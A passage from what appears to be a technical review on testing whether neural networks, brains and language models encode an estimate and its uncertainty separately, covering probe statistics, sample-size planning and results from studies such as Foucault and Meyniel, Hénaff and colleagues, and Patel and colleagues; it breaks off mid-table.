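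This ceiling errs in the opposite way, by being too low. Each half has only half as many patients as the directions under comparison, and the two cost directions come from the same patients, so they may share noise. The overlap between identical codes could therefore exceed the ceiling. A fairer comparison would estimate each cost direction from a different half of the patients.

### Transfer and null results

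Transfer scores avoid part of the problem because a noisy probe is equally noisy at every level where it is tested. In the example with 100 forecasts per class, suppose the direction turns by 60 degrees between 20 and 30 °C, so the true cosine is 0.5. The probe has an AUC of 0.75 at 20 °C and 0.63 at 30 °C, which correspond to separations of 0.94 and 0.47. The ratio of these separations is 0.5, which matches the true cosine, whereas the cosine between the two estimated directions would be only 0.05.

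The ratio works only if the researcher reports both within-level performance and transfer at the same training size. This is easy to get wrong with three temperatures, because a probe trained at 20 and 25 °C has twice as many examples as one trained at 30 °C alone. With 200 examples per class instead of 100, its AUC at 30 °C would be 0.82 if all the directions were identical. If its direction were 42 degrees away from the one at 30 °C, its AUC would be 0.75, the same as that of the probe trained at 30 °C, so the larger training set would hide the difference in direction.

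Johnston and colleagues tested each classifier on a held-out tenth of the trials from its own side of the screen and on trials from the other side, so both scores come from the same weights. Their formula for transfer errors also accounts for noise in the training means by adding the squared standard error of the means to the squared nonlinear distance. Having too few trials therefore lowers the predicted transfer, as an interaction would.

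A transfer AUC near 0.5 needs a margin of error before it can count as evidence of separate codes. With n test cases in each class and no true signal, the standard error is

√((2n + 1) / (12n²)) ≈ 1/√(6n)

With 50 test cases per class, an observed AUC of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.058, so it is compatible with true values from about 0.39 to 0.61. Halving the standard error requires four times as many cases. This standard error covers only the variation from the choice of test cases, and training the probe on different examples would add more.

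The probe's performance at its own level determines what that range rules out. An AUC of 0.61 corresponds to a separation of 0.41. If the within-level separation is 3, the cosine between the directions is at most about 0.14. But if the within-level AUC is 0.75, the same null result allows a cosine as high as 0.43, which corresponds to directions only 64 degrees apart.

The same caution applies to a null result for angles. Johnston and colleagues found that, while the monkeys were looking at the second offer, the direction for its value was not significantly correlated with the direction for the remembered value of the first offer in any region. They describe the two directions as orthogonal. But they could not decode the remembered value in the ventral striatum, so its estimated direction there may be mostly noise, which would make it nearly orthogonal to any other direction.

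### What counts as a replicate

All these formulas assume that the n cases are independent. Prompts from one template are not, because they share its wording, and any effect of that wording appears in every one of them. If a researcher uses m prompts from each template and two prompts from the same template have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

total prompts / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 prompts split evenly across ten templates, with a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the effective sample size is 92. Adding more prompts from these templates cannot raise it above 100 at that correlation.

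Liu and colleagues tested whether models became more willing to predict diabetes as the penalty for missed cases rose, and less willing as the penalty for false alarms rose. The two larger models passed the main test with the original template but failed it with both paraphrases. Testing hundreds more patients with the original template would not have revealed this dependence on wording.

Estimating two directions from the same material also inflates the cosine between them. In the speech model, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotion directions came from using the same speakers for both. The crossed design has the same weakness, because all three temperatures use the same 80 patterns. A pattern that produces unusual activity whatever the temperature shifts all three estimated uncertainty directions the same way. To avoid this, the researcher can estimate the direction at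 20 °C from half of the patterns and the one at 30 °C from the other half.

Layers of one model are not independent replicates either. In most language models, each layer adds its output to the activity it receives, so neighbouring layers carry much of the same activity. An effect that appears in 30 of 32 layers is therefore closer to one independent result than to 30.

In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples. The range of scores across folds shows how sensitive the result is to the split, but it isn't a confidence interval for new data. To get one, a researcher has to resample the largest independent units, such as templates, speakers or animals. Scheib and colleagues resampled whole mice, although they recorded hundreds of cell bodies and dendrites.

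The evidence that uncertainty has the same direction at *every* temperature also depends on how many temperatures the researcher tests. Suppose transfer succeeds at three temperatures chosen at random. Even if each test is error-free, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of temperatures where transfer would fail is 63 percent. With ten temperatures the limit is 26 percent, and with 59 it is 5 percent. Adding more forecasts at the same three temperatures doesn't lower the limit. Fewer temperatures may be enough in practice because codes usually change smoothly with temperature, but relying on this means making an assumption about the network.

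### Fewer dimensions and stronger penalties

Reducing the number of dimensions before estimating a direction removes much of the noise. Suppose a researcher keeps 50 of the 4,096 dimensions, and these contain 80 percent of the squared signal. With 100 forecasts per class, the expected cosine between two estimates is 7.2/(7.2 + 1), or 0.88, compared with 0.10 before the reduction. Large cosines are also more likely to occur by chance in 50 dimensions, so the null model must use the reduced space.

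However, PCA limits the comparison to the components it keeps. Suppose the uncertainty directions at 20 and 30 °C each have half of their squared length along a shared high-variance direction and half along low-variance directions that are orthogonal to each other. Their true cosine is 0.5, but if PCA keeps only the high-variance direction, the measured cosine is 1. PCA may be especially likely to distort the comparison of uncertainty directions if uncertainty changes the activity less than the estimate does.

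Selecting individual units works well when only a few carry the signal. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) gives an example with 100 cases and 1,000 features, of which only the first ten carry signal. Using two of these features separates the classes well, but using 200 features adds so much noise that it outweighs the signal. Finding the right features is harder, because some useless ones will correlate with the labels by chance. If a researcher picks units that respond to spread and then estimates their direction from the same data, those chance correlations become part of the direction. The selection, like PCA, should use data separate from those used to estimate the direction.

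Regularisation keeps all the dimensions but limits how closely a probe can fit the noise. A probe designed to cancel correlated noise needs an estimate of the noise covariance, and without regularisation that estimate is unreliable when there are more dimensions than cases. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) describes a result in which a classifier that ignored correlations between features outperformed one that used them.

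A ridge penalty also biases the estimated direction. It shrinks a probe's weights most along low-variance directions, which pulls every probe towards the high-variance ones. Two probes for different variables may then look more alike than they would without the penalty. The split-half correction can't remove this bias, because it only measures how repeatable an estimate is, and the penalty biases the estimates from both halves of the data in the same way.

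### Choosing n in advance

The formula for the expected cosine gives a starting point. Solving it for n gives

n = (2σ²d/δ²) × r/(1 − r)

For a reliability of 0.8 with δ = 3σ and 4,096 equal dimensions, this is about 3,600 forecasts per class at each temperature. The crossed design has 80. Pairing and uneven noise should reduce the requirement, but by an amount that is hard to calculate, so it is better to simulate the study:

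1. Collect a small pilot dataset with several templates. Estimate the noise covariance, the correlation within templates and the strength of the signal.
2. Choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as a cosine of 0.8 between the uncertainty directions at two temperatures.
3. Generate artificial activity from the model with an interaction, setting a, b and c to produce the chosen cosine. Add noise with the pilot covariance, including a component that all prompts from one template share.
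4. Run the entire planned analysis on the artificial data, with the same preprocessing, splits, corrections and null models.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times for identical directions, for unrelated ones and for the smallest difference that matters.
6. Increase the number of templates, prompts or levels until the analysis reports a difference between identical directions at most 5 percent of the time and detects the smallest important difference at least 80 percent of the time.

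Noise inflates the estimate of signal strength in the first step. With 100 pilot forecasts per class, the squared distance between the two class averages would be about 91σ², of which only 9σ² is signal. Using this distance uncorrected would give a separation of about 9.5σ instead of 3σ, and the planned study would be far too small. To avoid this bias, the difference between the class averages can be computed separately in two halves of the pilot data. The dot product of the two differences then estimates the squared separation.

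Each simulated run should record the angle between the estimated and true directions as well as the probe's score, because the true direction is known only in simulation. *Multiway sparse distance weighted discrimination* (2021) does this for a new classifier at several signal strengths. The new method came closest to the true direction, but its error rates were only competitive with those of the other methods. A sample size chosen for classification accuracy alone will usually be too small for a study of angles.

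## Results from small trained networks and brain recordings

The easiest networks to test are small ones trained on a task with a known solution. If researchers write the program that generates the inputs, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct estimate and uncertainty at every moment, then check a probe's output against them.

### Predicting zeros and ones

In *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction in stochastic, changing, and structured environments*, Foucault and Meyniel (2021) trained networks on sequences of 380 zeros and ones. The probability of a 1 was hidden from the networks, and at each step it had a 1 in 75 chance of jumping to a new value between 0 and 1. After each digit, the network had to give the probability that the next digit would be a 1. Training rewarded only the accuracy of these predictions.

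The *ideal observer* for this task is a program that applies Bayes' rule with the correct assumptions about how the sequences are generated. It keeps a distribution over the hidden probability. Its estimate is the mean of that distribution, and Foucault and Meyniel define the estimate's precision as minus the logarithm of the distribution's standard deviation. Precision reflects uncertainty about the probability, so it can change while the estimate stays the same, unlike the variance of a yes/no outcome.

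A good predictor needs this uncertainty. When the estimate is precise, a surprising digit should hardly change it, but shortly after a jump each new digit should change it a lot. The *effective learning rate* measures this:

learning rate = (new estimate − old estimate) / (new digit − old estimate)

If the estimate is 0.6 and the next digit is a 1, a rise to 0.68 means a learning rate of 0.08/0.4, or 0.2.

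The networks had 11 recurrent units, whose activity depends on the latest digit and on the units' own activity one step earlier. The main type also had *gating*, which works roughly like this:

new activity = z × old activity + (1 − z) × candidate activity

The network computes both the candidate and z, a number between 0 and 1, from the digit and the old activity. Its current activity can therefore control how strongly a new digit changes that activity. Foucault and Meyniel compared this type of network with three reduced types. One lacked gating, one lacked connections between different units, and one kept its recurrent weights at their random starting values. They trained 20 networks of each type.

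They then fitted a linear probe for the ideal observer's precision. The probe had only 11 weights and a constant, fitted to 342,000 time steps, so overfitting was not a concern. On new sequences, the probe's output had a median correlation of 0.82 with the ideal observer's precision in the gated networks. It also had a correlation of −0.79 with the network's next learning rate. For the ideal observer, the correlation between precision and the next learning rate was −0.88.

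### The ideal observer as the benchmark

Some of that 0.82 could come from the estimate. If the hidden probability never jumped, the ideal observer's estimate after ten digits, five of them 1s, would be 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.14. After ten 1s in a row, it would be 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The two sequences are equally long, but the standard deviation is smaller when the estimate is near 0 or 1. A probe could therefore predict precision fairly well by detecting how far the estimate is from 0.5.

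Foucault and Meyniel measured the overlap between the precision read by the probe and the network's prediction by calculating their mutual information. The performance figures give a network's improvement over always predicting 0.5 as a share of the ideal observer's improvement.

| | Performance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 100% | 0.6 |
| Gated network | 99% | 0.7 |
| No connections between units | 96% | 1.3 |
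| Untrained recurrent weights | 88% | 1.9 |
| No gating | 94% | 5.2 |

The right benchmark for these values is the dependence in the ideal observer, 0.6, rather than zero. The correct precision itself shares information with the correct estimate, so an accurate readout of precision must share some too. The gated networks come close to this benchmark, while in the networks without gating the "precision" largely restates the prediction.

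A correlation coefficient would not have detected this dependence. Swapping all the zeros and ones in a sequence changes an estimate of 0.9 to 0.1 but leaves the precision unchanged, so the ideal observer's estimate and precision are uncorrelated over many sequences.

The match between 0.7 and 0.6 is a little less impressive than it looks. If we added unrelated noise to the ideal observer's precision until it was only as accurate as the probe, its mutual information with the estimate would fall below 0.6, and that lower figure would be a fairer comparison for a noisy probe. Two codes can also share the same amount of information with the estimate in different ways. Neither point comes close to explaining the gap between 0.7 and 5.2.

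Foucault and Meyniel also tracked the activity of individual networks through runs of 1s that came after different sequences. When the ideal observer's estimate was about the same but its precision differed, the gated network was in different states. When precision was lower, the network's prediction changed more over the next three steps. In the network without gating, the activity paths mostly overlapped.

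In a harder task, the chance of a 1 depended on the previous digit, so the networks had to estimate two hidden probabilities. New gated networks, again with 11 units, reached 98 percent of optimal performance. Linear probes could read both estimates, with correlations of 0.97, and both precisions, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.76. The networks encoded both probabilities throughout, even though each prediction depends on only one of them.

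### Changing precision with the estimate held fixed

The probe results so far are correlations. To find out whether the networks used the precision signal, Foucault and Meyniel changed the activity directly. A network's prediction depends on its activity only through the weighted sum w_p·h, where h is the activity and w_p the network's output weights. Let w_s be the weights of the precision probe. At a chosen time step, they added a vector q to the activity that met three conditions:

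q·w_p = 0,  q·w_s = δ  and  |q| = a fixed length

The first condition leaves the prediction unchanged. The second changes the precision reading by δ. The third makes every disturbance the same size, so that a larger change in precision doesn't also disturb the network more.

With three units, suppose that the prediction readout is w_p = (1, 0, 0) and the precision readout is w_s = (1, 1, 0). Adding a multiple of w_s would also change the prediction, because both vectors give weight to the first unit. Removing the shared part leaves (0, 1, 0). The vector (0, 0.2, 0.46) then changes the precision by 0.2 without changing the prediction, and has a length of about 0.5. Its third component affects neither readout and is there only to bring the vector to the required length. In the real networks, nine dimensions affected neither readout, and the researchers chose a random direction within them each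 time.

They did this at 1,000 time points, with five values of δ, and let the network process one more digit. The prediction hadn't changed, so its error on that digit hadn't either. In the gated networks, the learning rate still varied with δ, and lower precision led to larger updates. The effect disappeared in all three reduced types of network.

This is good evidence of functionality, one of the four criteria for a representation. It doesn't test whether changing uncertainty leaves the estimate unchanged, because the method guarantees that for the current time step. The estimate does change one step later, as it should, because a network whose uncertainty never affected its later estimates would be worse at the task. Two codes can therefore be separate at one moment and still interact over time.

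One weakness is that the perturbation may have put the networks into states they would never reach on their own, because w_s contains probe weights rather than a coding direction. The random component makes this more likely. A gentler perturbation would add the average difference in activity between high-precision and low-precision moments with the same prediction.

Foucault and Meyniel didn't use cross-condition decoding, compare the direction for precision across different estimates, or report the angle between the prediction and precision vectors. They made the two axes perpendicular in their plots for display. Cross-condition decoding would be especially useful here because a probe that inferred precision from the estimate, if trained only on estimates below 0.5, would rank precision in reverse above 0.5, as in the yes/no example. The angle would be less informative because 95 percent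 of random pairs of directions in 11 dimensions are 55 to 125 degrees apart, although averaging over 20 networks would help.

### Decoding a posterior is not enough

Recovering the correct uncertainty with a probe doesn't show that the network computed it, because the information may already have been in the input. For example, if two groups of the temperature-tuned neurons from the population code produce spike counts of 4, 8, 4 and 1, 2, 1, the combined counts are 5, 10, 5, which give an estimate of 15 °C with a standard deviation of 0.9 °C. If a layer merely copied all six counts, a linear probe could still read precision from their total at every temperature, so even cross-condition decoding can succeed on a layer that has computed nothing.

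Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term "readout fallacy" for inferring that a network represents its own uncertainty because a larger network built on it performs optimally. Earlier researchers had trained a network to combine two sources of evidence, frozen it, and built it into a larger network with a third source. The larger network performed optimally, but Kalburge and Lengyel point out that it would have done so even if the frozen part had only copied its input.

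To address this, they also require *minimality*, meaning that the activity should contain the posterior and as little else about the input as possible. In the example, exchanging the two groups' counts leaves the posterior unchanged, so a minimal code would be the same for both versions. They test for minimality with two non-linear probes, one that tries to recover the posterior and one that tries to reconstruct the input. If the code is minimal, only the first succeeds. They call the method the *functional information bottleneck*.

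The tested networks had 100 input neurons, in two groups of 50, and a hidden layer of 200 units. In one task, both groups responded to the same stimulus and the network had to estimate it. In another, each group responded to its own stimulus and the network had to estimate the sum of the two stimuli. The strength of each group's response, its *gain*, varied from trial to trial among five values from 0.25 to 1.25. A lower gain means fewer spikes and so more uncertainty.

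To test generalisation, Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks on only some gains:

| Condition | Gains in training | Gains in testing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 | the same |
| Interpolation | 0.25, 1.25 | 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.75, 1, 1.25 |

Training a network at some levels of uncertainty and testing it at others resembles cross-condition decoding, except that in cross-condition decoding only the probe's training is limited to some levels. Good performance at the new levels shows that the network's estimates remain accurate, but not that its activity has the same format as at the trained levels.

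The estimates were close to optimal in the first two conditions and slightly worse in extrapolation. However, the input was generally as easy to reconstruct from the networks' activity as from that of a network that copied it. In extrapolation, most clearly when both groups shared a stimulus, the posterior was easy to decode at first but became harder as training went on. By the end, the activity held about as much information as a "mean-oracle", a comparison model that always has the right estimate but assumes the same uncertainty on every trial. The activity still encoded the estimate but no longer encoded the uncertainty, although the network's performance had declined only mildly.

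That comparison depends on which fixed uncertainty the mean-oracle uses. The paper's derivation sets the oracle's variance to the harmonic mean of the true variances. But the probes are trained to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior to the decoded one (a measure of how badly the decoded posterior approximates the true one), and the ordinary mean is the best fixed variance for that measure. If half the trials have a variance of 1 and half have a variance of 4, the harmonic mean is 1.6 and gives an average loss of 0.17, while the ordinary mean of 2.5 gives 0.11. If the published benchmark uses the harmonic mean, a network could beat it without encoding any differences in uncertainty between trials.

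Kalburge and Lengyel also trained gated recurrent networks with 13 units to track a moving quantity from 40 noisy measurements. The amount of noise differed between trials, and the network had to infer it. These networks tracked the quantity well, but the posterior was harder to decode from them than from either benchmark network, and it became harder still during training. Shrinking the layer to five units didn't produce a minimal code either.

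These results seem to contradict those of Foucault and Meyniel, who also trained similar networks without feedback about uncertainty. Part of the explanation is that the standards differ. A correlation of 0.82 with precision is compatible with a poor match to the full posterior, and Foucault and Meyniel didn't test whether the activity also contained old inputs. The tasks may matter too, because a network gains little in the tracking task by keeping track of its uncertainty. With that task's settings, a simple rule that always moves halfway from its own forecast to the new measurement has a typical error only 11 percent above the optimum at the lowest noise level and 3 percent at the highest.

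Independence also doesn't require minimality. A layer can hold the estimate, the uncertainty and a full copy of the input, and still allow a linear readout of uncertainty that isn't affected by the rest. Kalburge and Lengyel recognise this as a weaker kind of probabilistic representation and test for it by comparing linear with non-linear probes. When both groups shared a stimulus, the linear probes did well, but they also did well on the copying network. When the network had to add two stimuli, the gap between linear and non-linear probes was about the same before and after training. An untrained network is therefore a valuable control, because a linear code that exists before training can't result from learning the task.

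### Variability as a code for uncertainty

In brain recordings, researchers rarely know the correct posterior and must manipulate uncertainty through the stimulus. Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, analysed neurons in visual areas V1 and V2 of anaesthetised macaques. The stimuli were mixtures of striped patterns with 16 central orientations, five levels of orientation spread and two contrasts. Wider spread and lower contrast both make the orientation harder to judge. The design crosses orientation with both sources of uncertainty, so it is close to the ideal described earlier.

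Their proposal is that a neuron's average response encodes the orientation, while the variability of its gain encodes the uncertainty. In their model, the gain is a random multiplier with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of σ_G. The variance of the spike count is then

variance = mean + σ_G² × mean²

where the first term is ordinary Poisson noise. One neuron had a σ_G of 0.10 at high contrast and 0.25 at low contrast. For an average of 20 spikes, these values give variances of 24 and 45.

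For that neuron, gain variability had a correlation of 0.90 with orientation uncertainty over the ten combinations of spread and contrast. The median correlation over all neurons was 0.49. The ratio of variance to mean, a more familiar measure of variability, showed no relation to uncertainty (average correlation −0.06). Hénaff and colleagues calculated uncertainty from how much information each neuron's own responses gave about orientation. They therefore derived both gain variability and uncertainty from the same spikes, so the correlation may overstate the link between gain variability and the uncertainty of the animal's whole visual system.

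Is this a shared code or a separate one? The same neurons carry both variables, but in different statistics of their activity. The tests described so far fit this arrangement badly, because in the model gain variability can change with no effect on average activity. It then has no coding direction, and a linear probe would miss it. As in the ring code, a readout has to square the activity. Hénaff and colleagues suggest that the brain could compare neurons that prefer the same orientation, using

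σ_G² ≈ (variance across neurons − mean) / mean²

In practice, average responses changed too. Reducing the contrast roughly halved the example neuron's response, so a linear probe might still decode some uncertainty from response strength, as in the population code.

Estimating gain variability from one trial requires comparing neurons, because each neuron's gain changes slowly. A model in which each neuron kept one gain for the whole trial fitted better than one with fast changes in 85.5 percent of cases, and a variance can't be estimated from a single value. But the electrodes recorded neurons individually, so the researchers could test joint decoding only in simulation. With 250 simulated neurons, they could decode both orientation and gain variability from one trial, and orientation errors were larger when the decoded variability was higher. Because the simulation used the model they were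 proposing, it shows that such a readout is possible but doesn't establish that real populations support it.

Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) argue in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* that a code for uncertainty should respond similarly whatever the source of the uncertainty, since neurons in a study that varies only contrast might just encode contrast. The results of Hénaff and colleagues partly address this concern because they varied two sources, contrast and spread. Neurons whose gain variability rose more at low contrast also tended to show a larger rise with wide spread (correlation 0.69). Images without a clear texture also produced higher gain variability in V2, whose neurons respond to visual texture, but not in V1.

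However, gain variability might track the activity of neighbouring neurons and only coincide with uncertainty. In the model they use to explain the effect, gain variability is high when the neighbours' combined activity is low, and lower contrast and wider spread both reduce that activity. A stronger test would use a stimulus that increases both uncertainty and the neighbours' activity, such as a faint striped pattern with a strong distracting pattern on top. The model seems to predict low gain variability for this stimulus despite the high uncertainty.

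Shivkumar, in *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples*, shows that a sampling code and a population code are compatible. If V1 responses are samples from a posterior over image features, then under a linear model with Gaussian noise the same responses also form a population code for a variable such as orientation. Evidence for one code, such as variability for a sampling code, therefore doesn't automatically count against the other.

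### From neural uncertainty to choices

Anaesthetised animals make no decisions, so these recordings can't show that the brain uses the signal. Hénaff and colleagues point to another group's experiment that addresses this, in which two monkeys sorted striped patterns into categories by orientation. The best choice depended on how uncertain the orientation was. For example, if one category contained only near-vertical patterns and the other contained patterns of every orientation, a pattern that looked ten degrees off vertical would probably belong to the second category if the image was sharp, but could easily belong to the first if it was faint.

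The researchers recorded from V1 and trained neural networks to decode a *likelihood function* from each trial's activity. This function gives the probability of that activity under every possible orientation. Its centre provides an estimate, and its width the uncertainty. For comparison, they trained a decoder that could shift the function between trials but not change its shape. They fitted both decoders separately at each contrast, so the varying widths could not simply reflect contrast.

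Over about 110,000 trials from one monkey and 193,000 from the other, the full likelihood functions predicted the animals' choices better than those with a fixed shape. The researchers then shuffled the data, which kept the average width for each orientation but broke the link between width and individual trials. After shuffling, the advantage disappeared or reversed in separate analyses of the first and second halves of the stimulus presentation. The width therefore carried information about the monkey's choice on a given trial beyond what the stimulus could explain.

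This is evidence that one population carries both variables and that the uncertainty matters for behaviour. It doesn't rule out a signal elsewhere in the brain, such as attention, that affects both V1 and the choice. It also leaves largely open whether the two codes are separable within V1, because the decoder was a flexible non-linear network that could recover the width from a fixed direction, from overall response strength or from a pattern that changed with every orientation. A linear probe for width, trained at some orientations and tested at others, would distinguish some of these possibilities.

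### Moving a confidence probe between tasks

Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018) tested transfer between two tasks in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. In one task, people chose the brighter of two items. In the other, they chose the item they had seen in an earlier list. After each choice, they rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers analysed data from 24 people, who were right 77 percent of the time in the first task and 78 percent in the second.

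They trained linear classifiers to tell low confidence (1 or 2) from high confidence (3 or 4) in one task and tested them in the other. Activity in the anterior prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, predicted confidence in a task-specific way, while a widespread network along the frontal and posterior midline carried signals that generalised between tasks.

The study controlled well for movement. High and low ratings require different fingers, so a confidence probe might detect the finger. In half of the trials, people therefore pressed a number that the computer had chosen. In their whole-brain search, Morales and colleagues excluded areas where a classifier for button presses transferred between the two kinds of trial. The type of stimulus is harder to dismiss as a confound. Both tasks used words and abstract shapes, and in the memory task people were right 89 percent of the time for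 words but only 67 percent for shapes. High-confidence trials probably included more words, so a classifier could have done well partly by telling words from shapes. In the brightness task the difference was only 81 to 73 percent, so such a classifier would transfer poorly between tasks, and the poor transfer could look like evidence of a task-specific code for confidence.

Each classifier also had very little data. It trained on three patterns of each class from one task and was tested on six patterns from the other, so each person contributed 12 tests across the two directions of transfer. Even if these tests were independent, the standard error of the average accuracy over 24 people would be about 3 percentage points, so a result at chance would not exclude weak transfer. Classifiers tested within their own task trained on even fewer patterns, four in total, so a shortage of training data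 can't explain why transfer between tasks was worse.

The training and test trials here differ in the task rather than in the estimate. The results therefore bear on whether confidence has the same code in perception and memory, which is closer to the invariance that Lippl and colleagues ask for. They don't show whether either area encodes confidence separately from the answer. One could test that by training the probe on trials where the person chose the left item and testing it on trials where they chose the right one.

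Better data of the same kind would still not show how individual neurons encode confidence. The scanner divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, and for the analysis of selected regions the researchers also blurred the images over about 8 millimetres. Suppose one neuron in a cube responds to confidence in perception and its neighbour responds to confidence in memory. Their coding directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal, but the cube's signal is the sum of the two neurons' activity, so it rises by 1 in either case. A probe would then transfer perfectly between two codes that have no neurons in common. The scanner could also miss a shared code, because neurons that become more active with confidence can cancel out nearby neurons that become less active. It would barely detect the gain variability that Hénaff and colleagues describe,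 since random gains with an average of 1 hardly change the total activity of so many neurons.

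## Results from language models

Language models avoid the problem of pooled neurons, and researchers can repeat any prompt exactly. But none of the six studies in this section trains an uncertainty probe on some values of the estimate and tests it on others. One decodes both the estimate and its uncertainty without crossing them. The other five replace at least one of these variables with something related, such as whether an answer is correct or how long it is.

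### Forecasts and their spread

The closest match is Piskorz and colleagues' work on number series. They trained separate probes for three versions of the estimate: the mean and the median of 100 forecasts sampled from Llama-2-7B, and the *greedy* forecast, which the model produces by always picking the most likely token. Another probe predicted seven quantiles of the samples, from which they calculated the spread. Each probe has one part that classifies the number's order of magnitude and another that predicts its value within that order, because an ordinary regression would mainly fit the largest numbers, which produce the largest errors.

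On synthetic series with values between −1 and 1, the probe for the mean had a mean squared error of 0.006. Using the average of the series as the prediction gave an error of 0.035, and using its last value gave 0.087. The activity therefore contained information about the mean that these simple summaries of the input do not provide.

Piskorz and colleagues measured spread by the *interquartile range*, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, divided by the median. The predicted and sampled values correlated strongly. The predicted 90 percent intervals contained 90.5 to 91.3 percent of the samples, depending on the dataset. However, good coverage is weak evidence that a probe tracks uncertainty. If half of all forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 and half have a standard deviation of 3, intervals that always extend 3.85 to either side of the centre contain nearly all the samples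 of the narrow forecasts and 80 percent of those of the wide ones. Average coverage is then 90 percent, although every interval has the same width.

The correlation is better evidence, but part of it may come from the estimate, because the label's denominator is the median. The main results also lack an input-based baseline for spread, such as the scatter of the readings.

Piskorz and colleagues tested transfer, but not between estimates. A probe trained on series of 10 to 20 readings had slightly worse coverage at other lengths than one trained on 3 to 40. On real-world data, 90 percent intervals covered 88.5 percent of samples when the training data included series from the same collections, 82.1 percent when whole collections were new, and 67.7 percent when the probe was trained only on synthetic series. The last drop is weak evidence about how the language model encodes spread, because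 the probe can only predict orders of magnitude that appear in its training data. The synthetic forecasts were all below 10,000, while some real ones reached the trillions. The probe would fail on larger forecasts even if the model encoded spread in the same way at every size.

A crossed test would need little new data. Each synthetic series is a noisy curve multiplied by a random scale and then shifted by a separately drawn offset. The offset mostly determines the estimate, and the scale affects the spread. Someone could train a probe for raw spread on series with negative forecasts and test it on series with positive ones, after checking that removing out-of-range forecasts hasn't left spread and forecast correlated. For now, the study shows only that the activity contains both variables. Its probes are non-linear and have no single weight vector, so they can't be used to measure an angle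 between the two.

### Confidence crossed with correctness

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for separate signals of uncertainty and correctness in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using cases where the model was unsure but right, or confident but wrong. They analysed each layer with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds the layer's activity from a large dictionary of directions called features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, each layer has 4,096 units and its dictionary has 32,768 features.

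The models answered 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. Patel and colleagues used half of the questions to find features and half to test them. They measured uncertainty by the entropy over the four options, called the lowest quarter "confident" and the highest quarter "uncertain", and dropped the middle half. This gives a two-by-two split:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
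|---|---|---|
| Confident | Reference group | Compared with the reference to find incorrectness features |
| Uncertain | Compared with the reference to find uncertainty features | Not used to find features |

Compared with the reference group, a "pure uncertainty" feature is significantly more active (p < 0.05) in the uncertain-correct group but not in the confident-incorrect group. A "pure incorrectness" feature shows the reverse pattern, and a "confounded" feature is significant in both comparisons. To check the thresholds, Patel and colleagues repeated the classification on all questions, split at the median entropy.

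| Features | Llama | Gemma | Same label after median split (Llama) | Same label after median split (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | 7,766 | 38.7% | 61.1% |
| Pure incorrectness | 255 | 3,778 | 7.5% | 16.4% |
| Confounded | 102 | 934 | 90.2% | 63.1% |

On a multiple-choice question, the estimate is the option the model ranks highest. Correctness is a separate variable because it also depends on an answer key outside the model. If the model confidently picks B on two questions and is right on only one, the estimates are the same but the correctness differs. Fixing a mistake in the key would also change whether an answer counts as correct without changing the network.

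A feature that encodes only the estimate can therefore be mistaken for an uncertainty feature. Suppose a model picks option A for 40 percent of the questions it is unsure about and 25 percent of those it is confident about. A feature that is active whenever the model favours A would be active for 15 percentage points more of the unsure questions, a difference of about five standard errors with 500 questions in each group. Reordering the options would solve this problem, since every question could appear with the favoured answer in each of the four positions. Researchers could train a probe for entropy on questions where the model favours A or B and test it on questions where the model favours C or D.

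A feature that is significant on only one axis may still respond to the other, because a test can miss an effect that exists. Each quarter of the discovery set has about 1,755 questions. If 90 percent of the confident answers and 40 percent of the uncertain ones are correct, the reference group (confident-correct) has about 1,580 questions, the uncertain-correct group 702 and the confident-incorrect group only 175. A feature that rises by 0.12 standard deviations in both of the smaller groups would reach significance about 75 percent of the time for uncertainty but only 32 percent for incorrectness. It would therefore often get the label "pure uncertainty" even though it responds equally to both. Calling a feature pure requires showing that its other effect is smaller than some margin.

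The median split supports the same conclusion. Only about 19 of Llama's 255 pure incorrectness features keep their label, and most of the others become confounded, meaning that they also respond to uncertainty once the groups are large enough to show it. Patel and colleagues argue that the strict cutoff isolates the cleanest features, but the small number that keep their label suggests that many were never pure. Some may be chance findings, because the study doesn't correct for testing thousands of features. With a two-sided test at p < 0.05 that keeps only increases, 10,000 unrelated features would yield about 250 false positives.

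Leaving out the uncertain-incorrect group also hides interactions between uncertainty and correctness. A feature might rise with uncertainty when the model is right and fall with uncertainty when it is wrong, and the procedure would still classify it as a pure uncertainty feature. The same data would allow a cross-condition test, in which a probe is trained to separate uncertain from confident answers among the correct ones and then tested on the incorrect ones.

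### What happens when the features are suppressed

Patel and colleagues also set features to zero while the models answered. Before suppressing several together, they used the discovery questions to screen out any feature whose removal lowered accuracy or failed to lower entropy. These are the results for Llama, which started with an accuracy of 61.91 percent and an average entropy of 0.824:

| Suppressed features | Change in accuracy | Change in entropy |
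|---|---|---|
| 63 screened pure uncertainty features together | Minimal | −0.38 |
| 137 pure incorrectness features, one at a time (average) | −0.03 points | +0.001 |
| 55 screened confounded features together | +1.10 points | −0.62 |
| Screened random features, the same number per layer | +0.05 points | −0.01 |

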